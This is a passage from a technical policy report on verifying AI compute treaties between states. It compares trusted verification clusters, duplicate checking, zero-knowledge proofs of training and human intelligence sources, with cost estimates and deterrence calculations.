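where N is the number of chips A uses, s is the share of their work that B repeats, and k is how many of B's chips it takes to match one of A's. Suppose A has 100,000 chips and B repeats 0.5% of their work. With A's type of chip, B needs 500. If the converted code runs at a third of the speed on chips from B's own suppliers, B needs 1,500. A Verifier that suspects A's type of chip should run its sample on both kinds, which takes 2,000.

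How much assurance B gets for its 0.5% depends on the kind of work. Answers to users take very little computing to check. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, or roughly one request per chip per second. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take one chip less than an hour. Even if B's re-runs were a hundred times less efficient, they would take about 85 chip-hours.

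Large training runs need far more, because B has to repeat what all the chips did between two checkpoints. If A uses all 100,000 chips for one run and saves a checkpoint every hour, a single check takes 100,000 chip-hours, or more than eight days on 500 chips. Saving checkpoints more often makes each check smaller, but A has to store more checkpoints. The table covers a 90-day run of a trillion-parameter model and assumes 14 terabytes per checkpoint, including the extra values that training needs. The storage price, about €18,000 per petabyte, follows from the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues.

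| Time between checkpoints | Chip-hours per check | Checks in 90 days on 500 chips | False share caught with 95% probability | Cost of storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 10 | 26% | €0.5 million |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 64 | 4.6% | €3 million |
| 1 minute | 1,667 | 648 | 0.5% | €32 million |

If A saved checkpoints every hour, B would have about a 60% chance of missing a run that was 5% false. Saving them every minute would fix most of this, but A would have to write about 230 gigabytes per second to its drives, which might slow the training. Running the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues on every segment would take 1.3% of the computing used for training, or another 1,300 chips of A's type. The number of chips needed for these tests grows with the size of the run, unlike the number of random checks.

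The cluster also needs enough memory to hold the model. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Repeating the training takes 14 terabytes, which would fill 73 of these chips and leave no working space for the computation, so about 150 chips seems a sensible minimum. Cankaya thinks an evaluation site could be as small as three server racks, each trusted by a different party. With 72 chips per rack, each party could check the model's answers to users but would struggle to repeat the training of a trillion-parameter model.

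### Machines, buildings and power

The following prices are round assumptions for late 2026:

- **Chips:** $60,000 each, including a share of the servers and networking. This is twice the 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100 alone.
- **Power:** 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A B200 alone can draw 1.2 kilowatts.
- **Building:** $15 million per megawatt for an ordinary data center with its electrical and cooling equipment.
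- **Spare parts:** 10% of the price of the chips.

Over five years, this comes to about $105,000 per chip, or $52 million for 500 chips and $210 million for 2,000. At the same prices, A's own data center costs $9 billion to build and equip, of which $6 billion goes to chips, servers and networking.

The allowance for spare parts has some basis in Meta's experience with Llama 3. Cankaya and colleagues derive from it a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 500 chips would then have about 88 failures a year. If one in ten ruins a chip, B would lose 44 chips in five years. B would have to keep replacements on site, since broken parts can't go back to the manufacturer.

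### Costs that a small cluster does not avoid

A room for 500 chips needs much the same protection as a room for 2,000, and some of the parts are specialized. Cankaya notes that manufacturers make the most secure power filters in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand. The estimate assumes that shielding and secure construction add $60 million to the cost of the ordinary building.

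Chip inspection is harder to price. If each chip takes three and a half years of microscope time, as an H100 does, inspecting ten chips in six months requires 70 microscopes. At $1 million each, they would cost $70 million. The ten chips that B destroys add well under $1 million. B could save most of this money by buying from suppliers it trusts or by borrowing microscopes from laboratories.

Guards and technicians are probably the largest expense. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so six posts for each side require 60 guards. If the two sides also employ 100 operators, engineers, interpreters and auditors, and each of the 160 people costs $250,000 a year including vetting and housing, the staff costs $40 million a year.

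The estimate also includes $50 million for writing the software and paying skilled teams to attack the whole system before anyone relies on it. Funders have so far spent much less on related work. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware mechanisms.

| Cost over five years, in millions of dollars | 500 chips of A's type | 2,000 chips of two types |
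|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 30 | 120 |
| Ordinary building and equipment | 15 | 60 |
| Electricity | 4 | 18 |
| Spare parts | 3 | 12 |
| Shielding and secure construction | 60 | 60 |
| Chip inspection | 70 | 70 |
| Guards and technical staff | 200 | 200 |
| Software and attack testing | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **432** | **590** |

The last four items make up 88% of the small cluster's cost and 64% of the large one's. On these assumptions, the costs that grow with size exceed those four items only above about 3,600 chips. That threshold drops to about 2,000 chips if B can manage with half the staff and trusts its suppliers enough to skip the dissection. Securing the site therefore probably costs more than the machines, but the machines could easily cost more if the Verifier wants two types of chip and the memorization tests as well.

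When a new generation of chips comes out, B has to buy and inspect new machines and ask A to convert its code again. B can keep the building and most of the staff. Cankaya argues that B doesn't need identical hardware to reproduce A's results exactly, as long as A records the details that affect rounding. B could then skip some generations, although it would need more of the older chips to keep up.

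### How the cost compares with A's data center

Cankaya expects that verification will have to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. This is one researcher's judgment, and Cankaya adds that even a huge cost would be sensible if verification prevented a catastrophe. The two clusters in the table cost 4.8% and 6.6% as much as A's $9 billion data center, or about 7% and 10% as much as its $6 billion of chips, servers and networking.

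The rest of the verification system has to fit within the same limit. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the center, which is under $1 million in this example. Optical taps on the connections between machines inside the center would cost 0.2–1.5%, or $18–135 million. MIRI estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jamming would cost less than 1%, or $90 million. Together with the storage that Cankaya and colleagues priced at €22.5 million, these items could cost nearly 3% of the price of the data center, which would bring the total, including the 2,000-chip cluster, to a little over 9%.

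The percentage depends heavily on the Prover's size. If A had a million chips and B ran the same number of checks of the same size, the cluster would cost only 0.5–0.7% as much as A's data centers. For a single giant training run, A would have to save checkpoints ten times as often to keep each check small. If A had 10,000 chips, B would still need about 150 to hold a trillion-parameter model, and the cluster would cost around 44% as much as the data center it checks. Cankaya's ideal of 1% therefore seems realistic only for very large Provers, or for small ones that share a cluster.

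If data centers share an evaluation site, sensitive data has to leave A's facilities, even if only in encrypted form. Cankaya would prefer to avoid this by putting a site inside each facility. But every extra site is another place from which secrets could leak, and it needs its own walls and guards. Suppose A's 100,000 chips are in ten data centers. If each site needs $60 million of secure construction and $200 million of staff, ten sites cost $2.8 billion, or 31% of the value of A's data centers. Using guards that the data centers already need to protect the taps, and automating most of the work, could reduce this cost.

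### Moving the records and waiting for results

If A saves a checkpoint every minute, each check needs a starting checkpoint of 14 terabytes and, unless the results match exactly, about 2 terabytes of final weights for comparison. The 648 checks in a quarter need about 10 petabytes in total, which fits on about 350 drives of 30 terabytes each. A trolley could carry them between two buildings, but using a neutral host would require escorted flights and guards for the drives at every stop.

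A one-way optical cable could replace the drives on a shared site. At 100 gigabits per second, it would load 16 terabytes in about 21 minutes, while the check takes more than three hours on 500 chips. The incoming line has to be fast, even though the outgoing one should be extremely slow. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading a full Llama model over a line limited to one megabit per second would take about 75 days.

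Long-term storage stays with A and is affordable according to the published estimates. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data costs around 0.01% as much as running the model on it. They assume that A keeps the data for a month, whereas Cankaya and colleagues assume a year.

Waiting times are harder to control. If checks arrive at random and each takes the same time t, the average wait before a check starts is

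wait = t · u / (2 · (1 − u)),

where u is the share of time the cluster is busy. For checks of 3.3 hours, the average wait is 15 hours when the cluster is busy 90% of the time and almost seven days when it is busy 99% of the time. The 0.5% in the example leaves no slack at all, so B would have to buy extra chips or run fewer checks. Investigations of failed checks need spare capacity too.

Meeting a deadline can cost even more. If A could not release a model until B had finished all 648 checks, and A started the checks only after training, 500 chips would delay the release by three months. Finishing within a week would take about 6,400 chips, and the extra chips would cost roughly $620 million over five years. A and B can avoid most of this by checking the early parts of a training run while the later parts are still running. Only the last segments and the safety tests must then wait until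 the end.

In a facility that both states use, wiping the machines would also take roughly 40 minutes each time, in line with Amodo Design's estimate for a system without disks. Wiping after every 3.3-hour check would use about a sixth of the cluster's time, so the two states would do better to take turns of several days.

### Getting the chips

A cluster of 2,000 chips is a small order. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024, so 2,000 chips are around 0.1% of one year's shipments of one product. But AI data centers have made memory chips scarce in 2026. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. A government could probably get what it needs by paying more. The shortage matters more if B wants chips from a small supplier that it trusts, which would have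 less influence over memory makers than NVIDIA does. The shortage may also lead B to buy whatever memory is available rather than choose a supplier for security.

Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. An American Verifier with a cluster on Chinese territory would need its own government's permission to send NVIDIA chips there. Sending them to a neutral country might also require a license, along with a promise that the host will not pass the chips on or let anyone study them. The cluster would have so few chips that China would gain little computing power by seizing them, so the agreement could include a standing exemption for a fixed number of chips with recorded serial numbers. The exemption would have to cover replacements too, or every broken part could require a new license application.

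### How long it would take

The published timetables seem inconsistent mainly because they describe different things. Harack and colleagues expect the neutral data center and the equipment that has to go into the Prover's own data centers to take a "few years" of serious effort in total. Their summary table lists rules on work in data centers as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of that effort. The estimate is an expert judgment and was not calculated from a work schedule.

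Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. They expect some simpler hardware, including limits on the connections between groups of chips and one retrofitted version of flexHEG, to take less than two years. The slow part in their account is building a mutually trusted chip supply chain, which could take years of collaboration. If B supplies the cluster, the two sides could skip much of that work.

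Cankaya requires deployment to take weeks or months, so the design relies on parts that manufacturers already sell. That time doesn't include the research that has to come first. Cankaya's draft still lists basic questions as open, including how to install the parties' machines together, supply them with power securely, and feed in data and instructions. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, while Cankaya expects taps on copper cables to need at least a year before manufacturing can start.

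Baker and colleagues suggest development and pilot programs first, then attacks by world-class teams, and only then manufacturing. If the first two stages take one to two years each and construction takes another year or two, the first cluster would be ready in three to six years. A and B could save time by preparing the building during the attack tests, but they might then have to rebuild it. Later clusters could take much less time, perhaps only months, as Cankaya hopes, if chips and cleared staff are available.

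These times hold only if the two governments agree on the procedures. They would have to negotiate who may enter, what counts as a failed check and how much information may leave, and more engineering wouldn't shorten those talks. But work on a prototype can start before there is a treaty.

### Replacing chips and inspecting nuclear sites

Relying on security features in A's own chips could be far more expensive than a trusted cluster if those features had a flaw that nobody could repair. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. At the $60,000 per chip assumed for late 2026, which includes servers and networking, replacing them would cost $240 billion. A trusted cluster for the same 4 million chips, with 0.5% of the work re-run on A's type of chip, would need 20,000 chips and cost about $2.5 billion over five years.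 Using two types of chip would raise the cost to almost $9 billion.

The comparison makes the cluster look better than it is. AI companies replace their chips every few years anyway, so the loss from replacing them early is only the useful life they had left. If the old chips had half their useful life left, the loss would be closer to $120 billion. The owners might also keep some of the old servers and networking. The replacement would be necessary only if a serious flaw appeared and A and B had no other way to check the work, whereas B pays for the cluster either way. A 5% chance of losing $120 billion has an expected cost of $6 billion, which is within the range of the clusters' costs.

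In the early 2020s, the International Atomic Energy Agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification, covering more than 180 states. A and B would together spend about as much to check each other if each Prover had 100,000 chips. Each side would need one cluster, costing $86 million or $118 million a year depending on which of the two it chose, so the total would be $170–240 million a year.

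Most of the difference comes from the kind of access. Nuclear inspectors visit sites, take measurements and leave cameras and seals behind, but they rarely need a permanent building for processing the host's most valuable secrets. The agency's budget also leaves out what states spend on hosting inspections and on their own intelligence. The agency's work costs more when it finds a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues quote it as calling a new inventory of a nuclear facility "time consuming and costly". B would face a similar expense after a failed check, when it would have to re-run far more than 0.5% of the work in the part of A's record that it doubts.

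## What can replace a trusted cluster

A trusted cluster needs guards, shielding and long negotiations mainly because A's secrets have to go into B's machines. A and B could make this arrangement less strict by each running every check on their own machines. A could also keep its secrets off B's machines and prove its claims mathematically, or B could rely on people who know what A is doing.

### Duplicate checking on each side's own machines

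Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on chips that two rival states can both trust. The 2026 draft divides the work so that nobody needs such a chip. The executor, a fast machine with ordinary AI chips, re-runs A's work. The instructor, a small, simple device, gives the executor its task, compares the result with A's record and controls what leaves the site. B has to trust only the instructor, which B makes itself. A and a third party each bring their own pair of machines, built from different parts.

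The instructor mostly compares bits and checks signatures. This takes so little circuitry that specialists can check the whole design by mathematical proof. Making the device probably doesn't require the newest factories, so a state that cannot make leading AI chips could still make its own instructor.

Suppose B wants to check an answer that A's model gave a user three weeks ago. A network tap hashed the traffic at the time, and B has the hash. The check then runs as follows:

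1. B sends the hash into the evaluation site over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, the receiving end has no laser, and A watches the fiber for any signal coming back.
2. A supplies the data behind the hash, a label for their contents, the model, and the details that affect rounding. These include the type of chip, the software versions, how A divided the work among its chips and how many requests they handled together.
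3. Glass splitters send identical copies to all three instructors, and each one confirms that the data match the hash.
4. Each instructor passes the request and the model to its executor but holds back the recorded answer. The executor generates an answer, and the instructor compares the two.
5. Programs at the site screen the job. They check, for example, whether the model is on the approved list and whether the user wanted something forbidden.
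6. The instructors compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless all three agree.
7. The verdict leaves through a gateway that A controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and it sends messages in batches or at random times, so B's device cannot hide anything in the light or the timing. A splitter returns a copy to B's device, which confirms that A has not altered the verdict.

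If everything matches, B may get back only the hash it asked about.

Because of step 4, a backdoored executor lacks information about which answer A wants it to return. B can therefore use chips it suspects, as with the declared weights in a training check, but not for the quick single-pass check.

A missing or mismatched file counts against A, and a failed re-run leads to an investigation, as in any trusted cluster. A disagreement between the instructors also leads to an investigation.

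The rule about disagreement lets any party block a result. A dishonest A could build an instructor that always reports "passed", which would turn a "failed" into no result. B would still learn that something had gone wrong, but not who was responsible. The agreement should therefore include a way for investigators to find out which of the three instructors disagreed with the other two.

B could abuse the same rule by making its instructor disagree on purpose. Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each such fault and wants a limit on how many faults the parties tolerate. The limit has to be strict because B can also leak information through its choice of which checks fail. By choosing which 26 of 10,000 checks fail, B could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

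### Why the guarded site remains

With duplicate checking, the two sides have to trust less, but they still need a trusted cluster. The three pairs of machines are in an isolated room inside A's data center, where they process A's weights and users' data. B controls some of those machines and can reprogram them, so Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room needs much the same guards and shielding as a cluster that B supplies.

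Both sides still have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the walls. They can inspect these parts because none of them contains logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Compared with relying on a cluster that B supplies, A gains its own machine to check B's. If the third party's instructor also reports "failed", A can hardly dismiss the result as B's invention. B can use AI chips from any source without taking samples apart, which saves $70 million on the cost assumptions for the 500-chip cluster. Three sets of chips instead of one add about $105 million over five years, so the net increase is about $35 million, which hardly changes the total.

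Engineers have built some of the parts needed to replace a trusted cluster, though for other purposes. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a small device that sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world and releases results only after checking them. Its prototype needed just 3,543 lines of hardware code. SAFER PATH spread a program across many untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether combining chips from different suppliers gives protection. Aircraft and railways also compare the outputs of several computers before acting on them, mostly to catch accidental faults.

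Cankaya asked that *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of these ideas, emphasize that the system is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

### Readers' objections

One reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the version of the draft on the forum LessWrong, objected that exact re-running is much more demanding than it looks. A single unpredictable component anywhere in the software breaks it, and any update can too. The reader expected this burden to drive both honest and forbidden work toward unmonitored machines.

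Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's latest code does so even when the number of simultaneous requests changes. Cankaya had also tested this for an earlier paper, using a program that reproduces an AI chip's rounding on other hardware for a four-billion-parameter model. The reader conceded this for answers to users but not for training. Cankaya does not seem to disagree, and suggested starting with checks on answers and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

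The same reader, following another commenter, raised a harder problem. Deterrence works only if an alarm means cheating, but the AI programs that look for forbidden uses will raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag one honest job in 1,000 and B checks 10,000 jobs a day, B gets about ten false alarms daily. If one job in 10,000 is really forbidden, A's cheating adds about one real alarm a day, and B may have learned by then to dismiss such alarms. The draft acknowledges the danger and calls for tests to find out what causes false alarms, but treats the procedure for investigating alarms as out of scope.

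The objection is much less serious for checking whether A used an approved model, because the instructors can compare hashes and re-run the job. It is serious for rules about what users may do with a model. Cankaya considers secret misuse of an approved model the hardest violation to catch and wants the design to catch it, but the design is least certain to work for that purpose.

Another reader asked about training runs spread over several data centers, where the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data. Cankaya expects very large single sites to make such runs mostly unnecessary, and suggests randomly sampling the links for any that remain. When a commenter objected that hidden data centers would defeat the whole scheme, Cankaya answered that this problem is very important but outside the draft's scope, and more political than technical. A trusted cluster doesn't solve the problem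 of hidden data centers either.

One commenter wanted to start with cheaper, less precise monitoring. Cloud companies already collect data on power and chip activity, which might distinguish training from answering users well enough to trigger an inspection. This monitoring could be ready sooner than a full re-execution system. It would help B decide where to inspect, but it wouldn't show what A's chips had computed.

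### What pilot projects have built

As far as published accounts show, nobody had tested a complete system of this kind by late 2026. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 participants mostly agreed on what a first version should contain. In that version, A declares its workloads, and B checks them with devices added to the data center and an "egress-limited verification cluster", a trusted cluster with an output limit. Even researchers who want to avoid jointly trusted chips have kept the cluster in their plans.

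Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes the closest thing to a prototype. Amodo, an engineering firm, is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for re-running answers, on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It is also working on separate parts, and its *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways of hashing traffic on ordinary processors and on network cards that have their own processors. Cankaya imagines each party's machines filling about one rack, so the pilot could show whether the re-runs work in practice, but not whether the setup would survive an attack by a state.

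Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project aimed at that gap. Over 18 months, the startup will add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without telling Lucid in advance what they are, and the two will publish the results even if the defenses fail. The first setup relies partly on attestation by the chips, which Cankaya's design avoids, so its results will apply only in part to duplicate checking.

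One of Lucid Computing's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%. In a center with 100,000 chips, a persistent error of that size could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites Amodo's assessment of the wider field, which found that the algorithms had progressed well, but that the security of the re-run servers, the installation of taps and physical security were not on track. Attack tests of re-run systems had not started at the time of that assessment.

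AI companies have commercial reasons to develop related tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights. If such a tool used confidential computing, B would have to trust the chip maker again.

### Proving the work without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, A's secrets never enter a machine that B controls. A performs a computation

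y = C(x, w),

where C is an agreed procedure, B may see x and y, and w is secret. For example, w could be the weights of a model and x could include their hash. A then produces a short file that convinces B that A knows a w for which the equation holds. The file reveals nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

Such proofs have long taken far too much computing. In 2025, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for one language model at about 500,000 times the original computation. They also noted that the usual methods reveal the model's architecture, including its number of layers, because the architecture determines the equations that B checks.

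For answers to users, the problem is much smaller if B asks for proofs of only a sample of requests. Cankaya uses zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Without a proof, the same pass takes well under a second. But 100 of these chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If A cannot predict which requests B will pick and all the proofs succeed, B can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000.

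Extrapolating from much smaller models, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large. Even then, 1,000 proving chips would give the same assurance.

zkLLM's proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one A's chips ran, because it converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round after each operation. The conversion barely changes how well the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text, but the results don't exactly match those from A's chips. B could accept small differences, as in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. In training, however, small differences accumulate over many steps, so B would learn little about the finished weights from such a proof.

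### A design for proving training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that proofs could cover the largest training runs after all. Its design saves most of the computing by having A prove only the parts that B picks, and by checking a calculation that A has already done on its own chips instead of repeating it.

Before training, A commits to its data, its starting weights and a precise description of the procedure by hashing them. The hashes form a Merkle tree, which lets A later reveal one value out of billions and show that it belongs to the committed set. During training, A's chips also hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer of the model at every step. B's network taps separately hash the traffic between A's servers, because A could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that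 never happened.

Once the hashes are fixed, B picks a step and some random positions in the calculation. A repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the values into a program that produces the proof. The proof shows that the values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct, including the rounding. B sees neither the values nor the description of the model.

Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If Z = XY, each entry of Z is a long sum:

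Z(i, j) = X(i, 1)·Y(1, j) + X(i, 2)·Y(2, j) + … + X(i, d)·Y(d, j).

A checker with exact numbers can avoid recomputing all these sums. It picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether X(Yr) = Zr, which takes far less work. On AI chips, this shortcut rejects honest results, because the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check 4,605 random entries of each matrix, which reduces the work of proving a step by a factor of about 100,000. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is

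0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

But if only one entry in 10,000 is false, the chance is about 63%. The other hashes and the taps might still expose the change, but the paper describes this protection as a layered defense, not a mathematical guarantee. A few altered values might matter if A wanted to plant a backdoor in the model, but they matter much less for a limit on total computing. To break that limit, A would have to hide a larger model, more data or extra steps, all of which leave larger traces.

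Two further kinds of proof complete the system. At the start, A shows that the declared procedure runs on its machines by proving one full training step on data that B selects at random from the committed set. Later proofs can include a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and fail if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

### What is measured and what is missing

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost of a $100 million training run for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, at $2–10 million. The evidence behind the parts of this estimate varies:

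| Part | Share of training cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; a less efficient version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Proofs of sampled parts | About 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing recent weights | Less than 0.1% | Calculated |

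The largest item is the only one that rests mainly on a measurement, but the test conditions were far from those of a large run. The Llama run used 16,384 chips, about 2,000 times as many as the test. The measured overhead rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the texts in the test grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Large runs also split single layers across several chips, which must then exchange data. Existing ways of making that exchange repeatable reduce its speed by 64–89%, so the paper proposes writing new software for it.

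The older percentage compares the cost of a proof with the cost of the work it covers, while the newer one compares the cost of a few proofs with the cost of a whole training run. The difference between them therefore does not mean that proving has become 500,000 times cheaper. Proving a single complete step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000.

No one has yet proved a complete training step of a language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. VeriLoRA has proved single steps of a light form of fine-tuning, in whole-number arithmetic, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving a complete step in chip arithmetic the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

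They also need a reliable way to match the data on the cables with the values in the calculation, and an openly designed tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parts for each token, both common at the frontier. Their estimate of about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept therefore seems optimistic, though it is still much shorter than the six to ten years they expect for new verification chips.

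Proofs would remove the need for a room where B's machines handle A's secrets. B would have to trust the mathematics, a program that anyone can examine, and its own taps, which would still need protection inside A's data center. The paper also offers a weaker version that replaces the taps with signed reports from network cards, but B would then have to trust the cards' maker.

A trusted cluster would still have one advantage for safety tests, because it can keep B's questions secret from A. Without a cluster, A has to run its model on the questions to prove how the model answered them, so A sees them. The earlier commitment prevents A from changing the tested model, but A could train its next model to pass the same test. B would need new questions every time, while with a trusted cluster it could reuse a good set for years.

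### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Whistleblower programs and other methods that rely on people are among the six largely independent approaches to checking AI agreements that Baker and colleagues list. They need hardly any new hardware. A whistleblower program gives A's employees a protected way to report violations. Inspectors can interview staff about the declared work and compare their answers. National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and use satellites to look for large buildings and power lines.

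The result is an allegation or a lead, not a measured verdict. Its value depends first on how many people know of the violation. If n people know and each has an independent chance q of revealing it, the probability that it comes out is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for random samples. With q = 1%, that probability is 99% if 500 people know, 39% if 50 know, and 10% if ten know.

Automation could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. AI agents can already do much of the programming that used to require large teams, and they could also prepare data and supervise a training run. Misusing an approved model might require only a few officials and no engineers. A hidden data center is harder to keep secret because builders, electricians and suppliers have to work on it. Human sources are therefore likely to remain most useful for subgoal 2.B, where a trusted cluster does not help.

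Even a large number of people does not guarantee that someone will reveal a violation, because a state can choose loyal staff, tell each group only what it needs to know and threaten their families. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of workers after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In the formula, q can therefore be close to zero, and the chances are not independent.

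Interviews let B seek information instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Inspectors can pick staff at random, question them separately and ask about details that a false story would have to cover. But A can coach its employees or insist that an official sit in. In 2002, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people outside the country and without officials present. An AI agreement would probably need similar terms.

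A has reason to resist such terms, because a private interview puts its small secrets at greater risk than a well-guarded cluster does. An engineer who knows the 10-kilobyte training method could recite it in about eleven minutes, and no guard can measure how much information leaves in a conversation. B's inspectors could also use the meetings to recruit spies.

B may be unable to show its intelligence evidence without exposing the source, so A can deny everything and other countries have only B's word for it. The evidence may also be wrong. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.

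Even a good tip is useful only if it leads to an inspection, which takes a political decision. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections of data centers could start immediately if inspectors had access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspected site, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no state has ever used this right. Amodo recommends combining intelligence and whistleblowers with technical checks. B could use a tip to choose which part of A's record to sample, and a failed re-run could support a whistleblower whom A accuses of lying.

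### How the options compare

| Option | What each side has to trust | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster supplied by B | B trusts its own machines; A trusts its guards, walls and output limit | Design, with tests of some parts | A's secrets enter B's machines |
| Duplicate checking | Each side trusts its own simple device; both trust the splitters, links and walls | Working draft, with small pilots under way | Still needs an isolated, guarded room |
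| Zero-knowledge proofs | Both trust the mathematics and a public program; B trusts its taps | Shown for answers from mid-sized models; full training only on paper | Nobody has proved a full training step, and A sees the test questions |
| Human sources | B trusts witnesses and its own analysts; A trusts interviewers not to seek secrets | Available now, if A grants access | Few people may know of a violation |

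## When the added confidence justifies the cost

A trusted cluster is worth its cost only if it changes what A decides to do. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) measures deterrence in cryptographic protocols with a "deterrence factor" ε between 0 and 1. If a party tries to cheat, the honest parties catch it with a probability of at least ε. Higher values require more computation. In one of the paper's protocols, a party sends several copies of an encrypted computation, and the receiver opens all but one to check them. With matching protection for the inputs, three copies give ε = 0.5 and ten give about 0.9.

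Aumann and Lindell do not assume that a covert adversary avoids every risk. They expect it to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefits of cheating. For state A, the simplest version of this comparison is

p · L > G,

where p is the chance that B detects the violation, L is what A loses if B does, and G is what A gains by cheating. As long as the inequality holds, cheating does not pay.

This version assumes that A keeps its gain even after B exposes it. If A loses the gain when exposed, the condition becomes p · L > (1 − p) · G, which is easier to meet. When L is twice G, p must be above 50% in the first case and above 33% in the second. The first case usually fits AI better, because A can keep a copy of a forbidden model after B discovers it.

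Detecting a violation also has to lead to a response. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from sanctions and export controls to abandoning the agreement or even attacking. If A doubts that B would use any of them, L may be smaller than G, and even certain detection would not deter A. B should fund a credible response before it funds a cluster.

Suppose B's response is credible. The cluster is worth buying if it raises p past A's threshold, G/L, and nothing cheaper does. B can only guess at that threshold, so it has to estimate the probability q that the higher p changes A's choice, and check whether

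q · H > C,

where H is the harm a violation would do and C is the cost of the cluster. For a Prover with 100,000 chips, C is roughly half a billion dollars over five years. If q is 5%, the cluster is worth buying when the violation would do more than $10 billion of harm. That is a low bar for a serious violation between great powers, so the decision depends mostly on q.

### The weakest route

The cluster can make one kind of cheating very risky and still leave q at zero, because A is free to cheat in another way. Baker and colleagues' rule that detection is only about as good as B's weakest subgoal applies to spending too. The numbers in this example are invented:

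| Route | Without the cluster | With the cluster | With a better cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with chips to support a false declaration | 10% | 95% | 99% |
| Using a hidden data center | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Overall chance of detection** | **10%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The cluster raises B's overall chance of catching a violation from 10% to 40%. Spending more on it would not raise this chance further, since A will use the hidden data center. If A's threshold is 33%, the cluster is enough to deter it. If the threshold is 50%, the cluster won't deter A unless B also gets better at finding hidden data centers. If B could find a hidden data center only 5% of the time, its overall chance would be 5% with or without the cluster.

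Baker and colleagues point out that the rule ignores differences in what each route costs the cheater. A will actually choose the route with the highest value of

G − c − p · L,

where c is the cost of using that route. Suppose G is 100, L is 200 and B finds hidden data centers 40% of the time. The hidden route is then worth 20 − c to A, so it stops paying once secrecy costs more than 20. B can therefore deter A by making concealment expensive as well as by detecting it.

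A could also split a violation between the two routes, hiding a little work in each. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this, such as setting the limit for each subgoal at half of what the whole agreement allows.

### Chips that B cannot find

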